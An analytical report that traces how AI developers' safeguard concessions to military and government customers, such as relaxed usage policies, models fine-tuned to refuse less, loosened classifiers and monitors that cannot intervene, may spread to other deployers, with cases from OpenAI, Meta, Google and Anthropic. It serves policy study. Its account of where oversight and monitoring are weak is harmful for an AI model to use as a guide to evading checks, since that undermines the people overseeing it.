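# How safeguard concessions made to one major customer spread to other AI deployers

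## What a safeguard concession is and how it could spread

Developers are the companies that train large AI models, sell access to them and set terms restricting what buyers may do with them. A deployer is an organisation that uses a model in its own work or in a product. A safeguard is anything that limits harmful use, such as a written rule, a refusal trained into the model, a filter, monitoring, or a check on who gets access. A developer makes a safeguard concession when it relaxes or removes a safeguard, or makes it adjustable, for a particular customer or class of customers.

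Large customers have reasons to ask for concessions. An intelligence agency has little use for a model whose terms forbid surveillance, and a firm that tests computer networks for weaknesses may need a model that will write attack code. Early in 2026 one such request became a public dispute, when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) demanded that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, allow use "for all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused. The dispute was about what one customer should get. When a developer agrees to such a request, the concession may stay with that customer, or it may spread, meaning that the concession or its effects appear among customers and companies that did not negotiate it.

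### Where a developer can limit use

The most visible layer is the usage policy, the developer's published list of forbidden and restricted uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is a useful example because most of the other layers appear in it. As of November 2026, it covers anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including people who reach Claude through a cloud provider or another company's app. Some prohibitions apply to every use, including those on weapons development and surveillance. Other uses are allowed under certain conditions. For example, a lender that has Claude recommend whether to refuse a loan must have a qualified person review the recommendation before acting on it.

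A policy binds a business customer through its contract. Anthropic's commercial terms for customers buying Claude through Google's Vertex cloud service incorporate the policy by reference and let Anthropic update it (Anthropic, 2024). When the developer edits the public policy, the change applies to every customer on standard terms without renegotiation. A customer with enough bargaining power can negotiate a contract that departs from the policy. The default is the policy text and model behaviour a customer gets without bargaining.

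Developers train models to decline certain requests, so a model may still refuse a use that the customer's contract permits. To fix this, the developer has to change the model's instructions or its training, and may end up with a customer-specific model, which is a version trained or configured for one customer or class of customers.

Classifiers are programs, separate from the model, that score prompts or answers for harm and may block or report them. Anthropic describes "real-time safeguards that may block or limit certain outputs", along with a team that monitors use and can warn, slow down, suspend or cut off an account. A developer can loosen a classifier for one account while leaving it on for the rest, which makes classifiers an easy place to make a concession.

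The last layer is access control, where a developer decides who may have an account, in which countries, and with which safeguards switched on. Anthropic lets customers apply for "adjusted safeguards" through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, which cover fields where the same knowledge serves both defence and attack. These adjustments are also concessions under the definition above, though they go to a class of applicants under published criteria and no single buyer negotiated them.

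The layers can conflict. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, gives an example in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* OpenAI's 2026 Pentagon contract permits use for all lawful purposes, yet OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the classifiers and other controls it runs in its own cloud. If a classifier blocks a lawful use, the government's right to demand its removal depends, Tillipman says, on unpublished contract language. A generous contract can therefore come with tight technical limits, and presumably the reverse happens too, so the contract alone doesn't show what a customer has received.

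### One request, three customers

Suppose someone uploads ten thousand intercepted messages and asks the model to work out who is in touch with whom and where they plan to meet. Anthropic prohibits tracking people without their consent by monitoring their communications or associations. The ban extends to "analysis of previously collected data", so it clearly covers this request.

A consumer who tries this in an app faces every layer of safeguards at its default setting. The policy forbids the use, the model may refuse, a classifier may intervene if one covers the subject, and the user may lose the account if monitoring flags the activity. Consumers have no contract in which to negotiate a private concession, so only a change in the default would help them.

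The policy gives a business more room. A company that investigates fraud for banks needs no concession if the account holders agreed to have their messages screened, because the policy already allows that work. If they did not agree, the company needs an exception in its contract and quite possibly a looser classifier. The buying channel also matters. Under the Vertex terms, Anthropic received usage data, such as the volume of a customer's requests, but not the content. From that data it could tell that a customer was busy, but not that the customer was reading other people's mail. This safeguard was weaker for everyone who bought through Vertex, without any concession to a particular buyer, so a study of concessions has to separate such cases from negotiated ones.

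Anthropic's published policy allows it to sign contracts with certain government customers that tailor use restrictions to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities", if Anthropic judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. An intelligence agency's contract could therefore permit the analysis of intercepted messages that the policy denies to the consumer and the fraud investigator. But a model trained on the ordinary rules could still refuse, which is one reason for models like Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security agencies. Classifiers would need retuning, or they would flag the agency's daily work as abuse. Someone would also have to decide who reads the flags, since the messages may be secret. (OpenAI's stated solution for the Pentagon is to involve its own employees with security clearances.) A single concession to an agency can thus involve four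 or five changes, some in documents and some in software, and each could spread to other deployers separately.

### What a government gets without negotiating

US government agencies generally buy commercial software on the seller's usual terms. Under *12.212 Computer software*, part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) that governs most federal buying, agencies acquire it "under licenses customarily provided to the public", so long as those licences are consistent with federal law and meet the government's needs. Under the same rule, sellers generally need not grant wider rights to use or modify the product "except as mutually agreed to by the parties". The Pentagon's own version, *227.7202-1 Policy*, starts from the same position and has a similar exception for licences that "do not otherwise satisfy user needs". An agency that defines its need as unrestricted use can argue that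 the standard licence doesn't meet it, and the parties then negotiate.

How much bargaining takes place depends on how the agency buys, and Tillipman's article in Washington Technology describes the main pathways. In an ordinary commercial purchase, the vendor's terms, including its usage policy, are the baseline. When an agency adds an AI feature such as Microsoft Copilot to software it already licenses, the existing agreement governs, and changing the AI terms means reopening the whole deal. A fully negotiated procurement gives the agency the most latitude within the ordinary rules, but it is slow, and agencies tend to avoid it for AI. "Other transactions" are agreements outside the regulation, with terms set by the parties. The Pentagon used these in 2025 for awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

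The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates master agreements that other agencies order from. Those agencies inherit the terms GSA obtained and have little authority to change them. Tillipman worries that they cannot override a vendor's restrictions. But if GSA won a concession in a master agreement, every agency ordering under it would receive that concession without having asked.

### Three routes

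A concession could become part of the developer's own defaults. The developer would agree to something for one buyer, operate under it for a while, and then rewrite the public policy or retrain the general model along the same lines. It would have ordinary business reasons to do this, since one set of rules is cheaper to run than two and the lawyers have already drafted the exception. Because standard contracts incorporate the policy as updated, this route can reach the most people in the shortest time.

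Concessions can also spread through shared technology, which is harder for outsiders to notice because no public document has to change. A developer that builds a switch to turn off a classifier for one customer can use it for others, and an intruder might use it too. Training data made for one customer's model could end up in the next general model.

Finally, concessions can spread through the market. Competitors may match a concession to avoid losing the customer, and other buyers may hear of it and demand the same. An "any lawful use" term is easy to copy because it is only a few words long. It lets the buyer use a model for anything the law allows, even if the usage policy prohibits it. Some contracts make copying compulsory through a flow-down clause, which a main contractor must also impose on its subcontractors and suppliers. Companies may also concede out of fear. Tillipman argues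 that if hard bargaining gets a company labelled a supply chain risk, as the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, companies "have strong incentives to simply accept whatever terms the government demands".

### Why contract terms get copied

Lawyers and economists have studied how terms move between contracts for decades, mostly in bonds, loans and consumer software. *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (Kahan and Klausner, 1996) explains why a firm might adopt a term that does not suit it especially well. A term that others have already used has what Kahan and Klausner call learning benefits: fewer drafting errors, court rulings on its meaning, and investors who recognise it. A term that many firms will go on using also has network benefits, such as future rulings and a supply of lawyers who know it. Both kinds of benefit grow as more firms adopt the term, so a mediocre term can become standard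 and stay that way.

Kahan and Klausner also offer two hypotheses, one about lawyers' reputations and one about psychology, but make no claim about how much either matters in practice. A lawyer looks worse when a custom clause fails than when a standard clause used by many others does. People also tend to keep what they start with. In one experiment, 82% of participants given a lottery ticket kept it when offered three dollars instead, but only 38% of those given three dollars swapped them for a ticket. In another, students put the chance of nuclear war at 10.8% after a question that mentioned a figure of 1%, and at 25.7% after a question that mentioned 90%. A first draft may influence negotiators in much the same way.

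Kahan and Klausner (1997) tested the economic part a year later in *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)*. They studied event risk covenants, clauses of the late 1980s that protected bondholders against takeovers and similar shocks. They found moderate to strong support for learning or network effects and for costs of switching away from a familiar term. Underwriters, the banks that bring bonds to market, also had a significant influence on which terms firms chose. This finding may apply best to AI, where a few cloud companies and large contractors stand between developers and many of their customers.

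Under this theory, inertia at first hinders the spread of a safeguard concession, because the developer's standard policy is the familiar term and a single exception departs from it. If the exception becomes common, the same inertia makes it harder to remove.

Large AI contracts are negotiated, though, so newer research on negotiated deals fits them better than research on boilerplate. For *Precedent Terms*, Buccola and Hoffman interviewed twenty professionals in the market for leveraged loans, loans to companies that already carry a lot of debt or risk. About a hundred terms are open to negotiation in a typical deal, and most interviewees thought that few of them affected what investors earn. Since the parties cannot put a price on such terms, they argue from earlier deals about "what's market", and whoever wants to depart from recent practice has to justify it. A restriction on surveillance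 in an AI contract looks like a term of this sort, because it matters, it varies, and nobody knows what it is worth in dollars. If so, once one customer wins an exception, later customers who know about it can cite it in their own negotiations. Many AI contracts are secret, which should slow the spread considerably.

Mass-market software licences give reason to doubt that sellers automatically copy each other's terms. Between 2003 and 2010, 39% of a sample of 264 such licences changed at least one term materially, and some changed as many as fourteen. On average, the licences became more favourable to sellers, but they also grew less alike, even though anyone could read a competitor's licence. Terms that courts increasingly enforced became more common. Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler, in *Learning in Standard-Form Contracts*, found that sellers were more likely to revise terms from which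 they could learn by experience. This fits the route into defaults fairly well, because a concession to one customer also lets the seller try out the term.

*Revising Boilerplate* (Choi, Scott and Gulati, 2019) found that the key to widespread revision of a clause was an industry-wide event that led lawyers to expect others to revise it. Large law firms also seemed to speed up the change. A much-publicised government deal could plausibly be such an event for AI developers.

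### Telling spread from coincidence

Two developers can loosen the same rule in the same month for unrelated reasons. Four questions help to sort the cases.

- Did the concession come first? What counts is the date on which the customer got it, which may be well before anyone announced it.
- Is there a documented link? A statement by the developer would do, or a clause copied word for word, or evidence that two customers run on the same modified software.
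- Did people who never negotiated it receive it? The clearest case is a customer who asked for nothing and woke up to different rules. A later buyer who cites the first deal and wins the same term also counts, since that buyer had no part in the original bargain, but here the developer had a fresh chance to refuse.
- Could a common cause explain the change? A new law, a shift in politics or plain commercial demand can move many companies at once.

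A claim that a concession spread is most likely to fail because a common cause explains both changes. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* replaced a blanket restriction on political content with narrower bans on deception, disruption of democratic processes, and voter and campaign targeting. Anthropic said users had complained about losing legitimate policy research and political writing. If a large political customer had obtained a private exemption a month earlier, the update would have looked like spread, but the complaints would have explained it equally well. A company's stated reason does not settle the matter, because companies rarely announce that they gave way to a big client.

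These questions leave open whether spread weakens safeguards, since one customer's special deal can alarm others into demanding more protection. The loan market offers an example. In an "uptier", a borrower and a bare majority of its lenders agree to push the remaining lenders' claims down the queue for repayment. Borrowers carried out three of these in quick succession in the summer of 2020, and *Price Discipline for Non Price Loan Terms* (2023) reports that new loans then became likely to include a clause blocking such deals. The timing fits a response to the three uptiers, and the clause appeared in loans whose parties had nothing to do with them. But the paper describes the mechanism behind the change as unclear, so the link is hard to establish even in a market where researchers can compare the contracts.

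## OpenAI, Meta and Google rewrite their military bans

Between January 2024 and February 2025, three large developers loosened their public rules on military use. OpenAI deleted a ban for all its users, Meta kept its ban but exempted a list of governments and contractors, and Google withdrew a promise about what it would build. All three had defence customers or were looking for them, so these changes are plausible cases of a concession to one customer spreading to others. The published wording makes it fairly clear what each change allowed and for whom, but it is harder to show that any particular customer prompted it.

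### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", with examples that included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The rewritten policy banned using the service "to harm yourself or others" and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but it omitted the phrase "military and warfare", as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The changelog entry for that day in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) does not mention the omission, only clearer text and "more service-specific guidance".

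OpenAI's old policy barred an army's supply office from using ChatGPT to sort purchase orders. The new one seemed to allow this for any army that could open an account, since OpenAI had not limited the change to the United States or its allies. It still prohibited using ChatGPT to design an artillery shell. The policy was vague about uses between these two, and OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, declined to tell The Intercept whether the ban on harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the new wording left OpenAI room to support military operations as long as nobody was developing a weapon in the narrow sense.

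OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In August 2023, DARPA (2023) had announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest with cash prizes for building cybersecurity systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft agreed to make their technology and expertise available to the contestants. OpenAI brought up this project itself when reporters asked about the new policy. It told The Washington Times (2024) that the old wording had left it unclear whether such work was allowed, and that the update was meant to provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions". The newspaper put it more bluntly, reporting that OpenAI rewrote its rules so that its Pentagon work could proceed. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) that the old policy was "essentially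 a blanket prohibition on military", and that many people thought it ruled out projects that OpenAI considered worthwhile.

OpenAI itself linked its DARPA project to a change in the rules for all its users, which is better evidence than the Meta and Google cases offer. It is less certain that a concession came first, because OpenAI never announced an exemption for DARPA. If the ban covered the contest, OpenAI had made an informal concession by not applying the ban for five months; otherwise, there was no concession to spread. DARPA was also an unusual customer, because the models went to contestants rather than soldiers.

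The other explanation, that OpenAI wanted clearer wording, is only partly convincing. OpenAI did rewrite the whole page, and Felix said the aim was a set of universal principles that ordinary users could remember. But OpenAI could have settled the doubt about DARPA by adding a line permitting defensive cybersecurity. Instead it deleted the entire category, which also permitted a good deal of work that the old rule had clearly banned. Makanju's complaint, too, was mainly that the old rule was too broad, not that it was unclear.

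The old ban may not have stopped much military use. A reporter for The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) asked OpenAI how it would enforce the ban against the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the military and had spoken publicly of using tools like ChatGPT. A spokesperson replied with a link to the policy and declined to say more. DefenseScoop's *AI models will soon be trained with data from Pentagon's technical information hub* reported the same year that the Pentagon's research repository was about to try OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. The edit probably brought the policy partly into line with what was already happening.

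Larger projects followed. In August 2024 Microsoft and Palantir, a data analytics company, partnered to offer AI services, including OpenAI's GPT-4, to US defence and intelligence agencies in classified environments, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024). That December OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to improve defences against drones. Between the two announcements, OpenAI (2024) described a formal internal review for each proposed national security use. It also repeated that its policies prohibited "anyone" from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons, so on paper the weapons ban still applied to armies as well as consumers.

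### Meta exempts a growing list of governments

Anyone can download Meta's Llama models, subject to a licence and an acceptable use policy. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited use for "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and for materials or activities covered by US arms export rules. In November 2024, Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that Meta was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to companies supporting them. He named fourteen such companies. One of them, Scale AI, was adapting Llama for military tasks "such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

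The ban itself stayed in place. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, written for models released the following spring, repeats the old wording and adds references to laws on biological and chemical weapons. The military clause contains no exceptions. A reader who saw only the policy would conclude that Lockheed Martin may not use Llama for defence work.

Some of the named contractors had started using Llama before the announcement. Clegg wrote that Lockheed Martin "has incorporated Llama into its AI Factory" and that Oracle was already building a tool to help technicians diagnose aircraft faults. Meta had either given these companies permission privately or not objected, so the concession presumably predates the announcement.

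Meta soon extended the exemption to other governments. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*, citing Bloomberg, reported similar access for the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the European Union's institutions. The exemption grew from one national government to ten in about ten months. Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that Meta would consider further countries "in consultation with the US government".

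It is not public whether the allied governments asked for the exemption or, if they did, whether they cited the American one. The exemption spread only in a limited sense, because Meta made a new decision each time and could have refused. It also covered only one class of customers. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electric company that manages the grid for the City of Burlington, which may not use Llama to run the grid, whatever government certifications it holds, because the grid is critical infrastructure. A defence contractor, by contrast, may use Llama to plan military operations. The same page says that government agencies, researchers and any "other entity" with a prohibited use can write to Meta to ask for an exception, and that Meta considers requests case by case.

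Meta's ban is also harder to enforce than OpenAI's, because once someone has downloaded a Llama model, Meta cannot see what goes into it or comes out. The ban depends entirely on the law and on users' willingness to obey the licence. It therefore restrains Lockheed Martin, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, far more than an army beyond the reach of American courts.

Meta may have had a reason for the exemption that had little to do with pressure from customers. On 1 November 2024, a few days before the announcement, Reuters reported Chinese military use of Llama. If the ban was stopping only friendly militaries, Meta had grounds to lift it for them even if no contractor had complained. Clegg's stated reasons fit this explanation, since they emphasise competition with China and the hope that American open models will become the global standard, but a company that wanted defence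 business would say this too.

### Google withdraws a promise about itself

Google's rule dated from 2018, when employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. Google let the contract lapse and published a set of AI principles. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The principles also ruled out technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

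On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its AI principles with a version that doesn't list forbidden applications. Google now promises human oversight and due diligence, and still refers to international law and human rights, but as standards to align with. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, described the new language as vague. In announcing the change, Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead.

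The pledge limited Google's own conduct. A separate acceptable use policy bound customers who used its models, so dropping the pledge did not in itself give any deployer a new permission. It did remove an obstacle to future sales, and an argument that employees could use against those sales. In July 2025 Google won one of the Pentagon's four awards for prototype AI agents, according to *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). In 2026 Google agreed to classified use of its Gemini models for "any lawful purpose".

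No public evidence ties the change to a named customer. While the pledge stood, Google already shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, awarded in 2022, with three other companies, and it sold AI services to Israel's defence ministry. If the pledge allowed those sales, it is hard to see why either customer would have forced Google to drop it.

The prospect of future customers seems a better explanation. Toh and Ayoub describe an office the Pentagon set up in 2024 to bring AI models into weapons development, command systems and intelligence work. A company with a public promise against weapons AI would have been badly placed to compete for that work. The promise had also become easier to break. Current and former employees told Nolan that staff had lost much of the influence they had in 2018, and a former employee who resigned over Maven blamed layoffs, cost-cutting and a crackdown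 on internal communication. Google may have wanted to drop the pledge for years before it found that it could.

### Copying or common cause

OpenAI deleted a clause, Meta followed ten months later by granting exemptions from a clause it kept, and Google gave up a voluntary pledge three months after that. These differences are evidence against imitation, which the order of events could suggest, because a company that copies a term from another usually copies the wording too. None of the three justified its change by pointing to a competitor's policy.

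A common cause explains the timing at least as well. The Pentagon wanted language models, and both the government and the companies spoke constantly of China. On 24 October 2024 the White House released a memorandum on AI and national security, and OpenAI published its approach to such work the same day. Meta's exemption followed in November and OpenAI's deal with Anduril in December. The memorandum somewhat resembles the industry-wide event that Choi, Scott and Gulati found was key to mass revision of bond clauses, although OpenAI had deleted its ban nine months earlier. Competition probably added to the pressure, since every developer that accepted defence work made it harder for the others to stay out. But competition would have had this effect without any special concession to a first customer.

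Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on its military rules. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she argues that developers keep these policies vague and change them often so that their leaders can preserve "optionality". This explanation doesn't depend on a particular customer, because on this view a developer loosens its policy before it knows what any customer will want.

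Shoker's example is a $100 million contest, launched by two Pentagon units in January 2026, to build software for directing swarms of drones. The team behind one successful entry, led by Applied Intuition, plans to use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for machines. OpenAI said that any such use would have to comply with its usage policy. Shoker points out that the policy's ban on helping to "develop or use weapons" can be read as either allowing or forbidding a program that translates orders for armed drones, depending on whether one looks at the model alone or at the whole system. A developer with a vague ban can thus make a concession without changing its policy text. If OpenAI accepts the more permissive reading for one contractor, others will presumably expect the same, and outsiders couldn't detect the change by comparing policy texts.

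Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) covered ten leading developers, all of which published their permitted and prohibited uses. Only three disclosed how they enforced these rules, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. A longer 2024 paper with the same title collected the policies of thirty developers from their terms of service, model licences and stand-alone documents. Both papers cover policies at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether military bans were generally weakening.

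The closest thing to a historical study is *Silent Revision* (2026), which measures undisclosed changes in the frameworks that twelve developers have published for handling catastrophic risks. The researchers gathered fifty files, fourteen of them from the Internet Archive, but could not retrieve three versions that they knew existed. Only seven developers had at least two labelled versions to compare. For one of its frameworks, Anthropic had published an itemised list of changes but withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers could not check the list. There does not seem to be an equivalent study of usage policies. Three well-known cases can't establish a trend, and a developer that quietly kept its military ban would not have made the news.

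### The public rules in late 2026

Meta has not loosened its military ban for ordinary Llama users since 2024. The Llama 3 policy, which contains the ban, was still on Meta's website in August 2026, and the Llama 4 policy contains the same ban. But Meta has since released a newer family of models called Muse, so the Llama rules no longer cover all its models. Google has not restored its pledge. During the dispute over its classified contract in spring 2026, it told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

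OpenAI's policy has become stricter for most customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from October 2025, prohibited "weapons development, procurement, or use", explicitly including conventional weapons. It also prohibited national security or intelligence purposes "without our review and approval". The version that took effect on 20 November 2026 extends the approval requirement to law enforcement. The army supply office that could apparently have opened an account without asking in early 2024 now needs approval. OpenAI gave its 2024 concession to all customers by default, then limited much of it to selected ones.

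OpenAI can allow selected customers much more than before, though. Under the November 2026 policy, it may grant "case-by-case exceptions" to uses it otherwise prohibits, limited to the approved partner, use and conditions. Its principles for national security partnerships, published in July 2026, do not categorically exclude offensive military operations or help with targeting, though OpenAI promises heightened scrutiny of systems that automate much of the targeting. In January 2024, by contrast, Felix said the ban on developing or using weapons applied to any use, "including by the military". OpenAI still refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, decisions to use force without appropriate human judgement, and attempts to evade the law or oversight.

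The principles cover OpenAI's existing work for the Pentagon, whose 2026 contract allows use for all lawful purposes. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) presents them as part of its expanding work with the US government and its allies. By then, OpenAI had arranged special access for cyber defence with eight other countries and with EU institutions, a list that overlaps heavily with Meta's.

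For a few months these principles were separate from the rules for everyone else. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service that saves and compares policy pages, found only punctuation changes in OpenAI's usage policy between 29 June and 26 July, the period in which the principles were published. OpenAI then incorporated the principles into the November version. In this case, rules written for government partners entered the policy that binds all customers, and they added restrictions for anyone without OpenAI's approval.

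Concessions are likely to spread further among governments, judging by OpenAI's own account of how it will apply the principles. OpenAI expects its decisions on individual uses to "establish precedent" and build up a body of "case law". Buccola and Hoffman found that loan lawyers argue from earlier deals in much the same way. Each exception formally applies only to the partner that received it, but OpenAI's staff could draw on the reasoning behind it when the next agency applies. OpenAI plans to share these precedents inside the company, as far as secrecy allows, and has promised to announce only the resulting changes to the principles.

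## Anthropic's exceptions for government agencies

Anthropic kept a strict public policy and wrote exceptions into contracts with particular agencies, whereas OpenAI loosened its military rules for all its users at once. Anthropic's case is therefore a better test of whether a developer can limit a concession to the customer that wanted it. Between 2024 and 2026, the exceptions expanded to cover more agencies and more sensitive work. Anthropic's published policies contain little evidence that ordinary customers benefited.

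### The first exception and the standing clause

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had no general exception for governments. It prohibited tracking people without their consent and listed "battlefield management applications" among the uses forbidden to businesses. It permitted US law enforcement organisations a limited set of uses, mainly office work and analysing data to find missing people.

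By 6 June 2024, Anthropic's usage policy contained a clause that lets the company agree to different restrictions with "certain governmental customers". Anthropic still relies on that clause. *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now "Usage Policy")*, Anthropic's summary for users of that year's rewrite, lists new risk categories and disclosure duties but omits the clause.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced contractual exceptions under the clause for "carefully selected government agencies", which could now use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Its examples were fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomacy to work. The rest of the policy still applied to these agencies, including the restrictions on weapons, censorship,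 disinformation and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions covered only models that Anthropic rated at AI Safety Level 2, a fairly low rating in the framework it uses to match precautions to a model's dangers.

The clause is much broader than the announcement. It doesn't list permitted uses, limit how capable the model may be, or confine exceptions to intelligence work or to the United States. Anthropic could therefore widen its exceptions without editing the policy. The clause has the same wording in the June 2024 and November 2026 versions, so checking it would not have revealed the developments described below.

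### Claude Gov and the commercial model

Most of the detail about these contracts became public through a lawsuit. Anthropic sued after the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk in early 2026, and in August a federal judge ruled mostly in its favour. The ruling, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026), compares the commercial Claude with Claude Gov, which the Pentagon had been using since March 2025. The comparison relies largely on what Anthropic told the court, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that it could not meddle with military software. But the Pentagon, which had first argued that Anthropic had backdoor access to the model, later backed away from that argument.

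| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Training | May refuse classified or military material | Less prone to refuse it |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores for prompts, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | The public policy | Fewer restrictions, with two lasting prohibitions |
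| Enforcement | Anthropic can warn, slow down or cut off a user | Anthropic has no technical means of enforcement and no direct view of use |

The difference in training is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says that Claude Gov, a version of Claude fine-tuned for classified networks, is less likely to refuse requests about military operations or threat analysis. Agencies also asked for better command of certain languages and better analysis of cybersecurity data. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (June 2025), says that the models underwent the same safety testing as every other Claude model. None of these documents gives a refusal rate, so it is unclear how much Anthropic relaxed the safeguards it trains into Claude.

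By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's work permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and "certain intelligence collection". It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (the use of weapons that kill without human oversight). The district court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), from a parallel case, states that once a partner company has deployed the model for military operations, Anthropic cannot access the model or any classifier or monitor attached to it, and so can influence the model's behaviour only before deployment.

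The analyst in the earlier example has ten thousand intercepted messages. If they are lawfully collected foreign intelligence, the contract permits the analysis and the model is less likely to refuse. The monitor may give the prompts a high risk score, but it cannot stop the work. If the analyst instead has millions of messages between Americans, the contract forbids the analysis, but the monitor still cannot stop it, and Anthropic would probably not find out. The model might refuse if it has any tendency to do so left, but otherwise Anthropic depends on the customer to follow the contract.

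According to Anthropic, the government tests and approves every model before deploying it. These tests can show whether a model is fit for military use, but they are not designed to show the developer whether the military later follows the contract.

Anthropic told the court that its usage policy had "always prohibited" autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans "by its terms". The archived public policies support this only indirectly. The 2023 and June 2024 versions mention neither use, though both ban battlefield management and tracking without consent, which would cover many of the same activities. The two prohibitions seem to be what was left of broader public bans after Anthropic had exempted the Pentagon from most of the rest.

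The Pentagon seems to have been content with Anthropic's restrictions at first. Its counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for top secret work after eighteen months of vetting, while the restrictions were in force.

### More agencies and more uses

The exception soon reached agencies through intermediaries. In November 2024 Anthropic joined with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer Claude to US defence and intelligence organisations. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS* reported that Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, the use announced that June. For the Pentagon's work, the platform companies agreed to the special usage policy. A military unit that used Claude on such a platform would thus have received the looser rules without negotiating them. This counts as spread under the third test, but only among the kind of customers Anthropic had in mind.

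Concessions probably also spread through the model itself. Anthropic built Claude Gov using feedback from several national security agencies and supplied it as a common set of models. If Anthropic trained away a refusal because one agency complained, other agencies using the same version would have received the change too.

In October 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025), citing one unnamed source, reported that Anthropic also planned four additions to the permitted uses. Customers such as the Pentagon would be able to conduct cyber operations with Claude Gov, with a human in the loop. At the time, according to the source, Claude's cyber work was limited to tasks like analysing threats. Claude would also make recommendations about foreign intelligence as well as analyse it, and produce military content such as war game scenarios. Anthropic would offer sandboxes, which are test environments where customers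 could try out possible future uses.

Three months later, the court's list of permitted activities included offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, the latter of which was not among the four plans. The court's short description doesn't mention a human in the loop, so it is unclear whether that condition still applied. Although Anthropic could argue that a lawful military operation was never "malicious", the word it used in June 2024, its public policy at the time also banned gaining unauthorised access to computer systems, and it is hard to see how anyone could attack an enemy's network without doing that.

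Axios's source attributed the plans to better and more reliable models, and said that Anthropic had been considering them for months. Another possible cause is pressure from the Pentagon, which from September 2025 was demanding permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, then refused to give up the last two. Either way, Anthropic was mainly making a larger concession to an existing customer.

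The number of eligible agencies grew most in August 2025. According to the district court, Anthropic and GSA, the purchasing agency, agreed to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government. If that description is literally accurate, a model trained to refuse less became available to courts and congressional offices two months after Anthropic had said access was limited to people who work in classified environments.

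The court may have used "Claude Gov" loosely to mean any Claude sold to the government. Anthropic's announcement, *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of government*, emphasised work such as scientific research and services to constituents, which does not require a model tuned for classified documents. Anthropic's complaint refers only to "Anthropic services", and at least one civilian agency was using the commercial model in 2025. The agreement clearly widened access to Claude, but it is much less clear that the new users also received the intelligence agencies' permissions.

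Contract terms suggest that Anthropic's exceptions for some government agencies did not extend to ordinary federal buyers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for agencies buying through the reseller Carahsoft required them to follow the normal usage policy. An agency that needed wider rights to the service had to negotiate a written addendum.

Unlike most businesses, these agencies generally did not have to follow changes Anthropic made to its usage policy in the middle of an order until their next purchase, unless the law required the change. They could also negotiate over any update they considered material. Such terms protect a buyer from sudden new restrictions, but they would also delay any loosening of the default policy.

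In February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. GSA then ended the agreement that had given all three branches access to Anthropic's services in August 2025. The judges and congressional staff it covered lost access too, though they had no part in the dispute over autonomous weapons.

### The CDC and the commercial defaults

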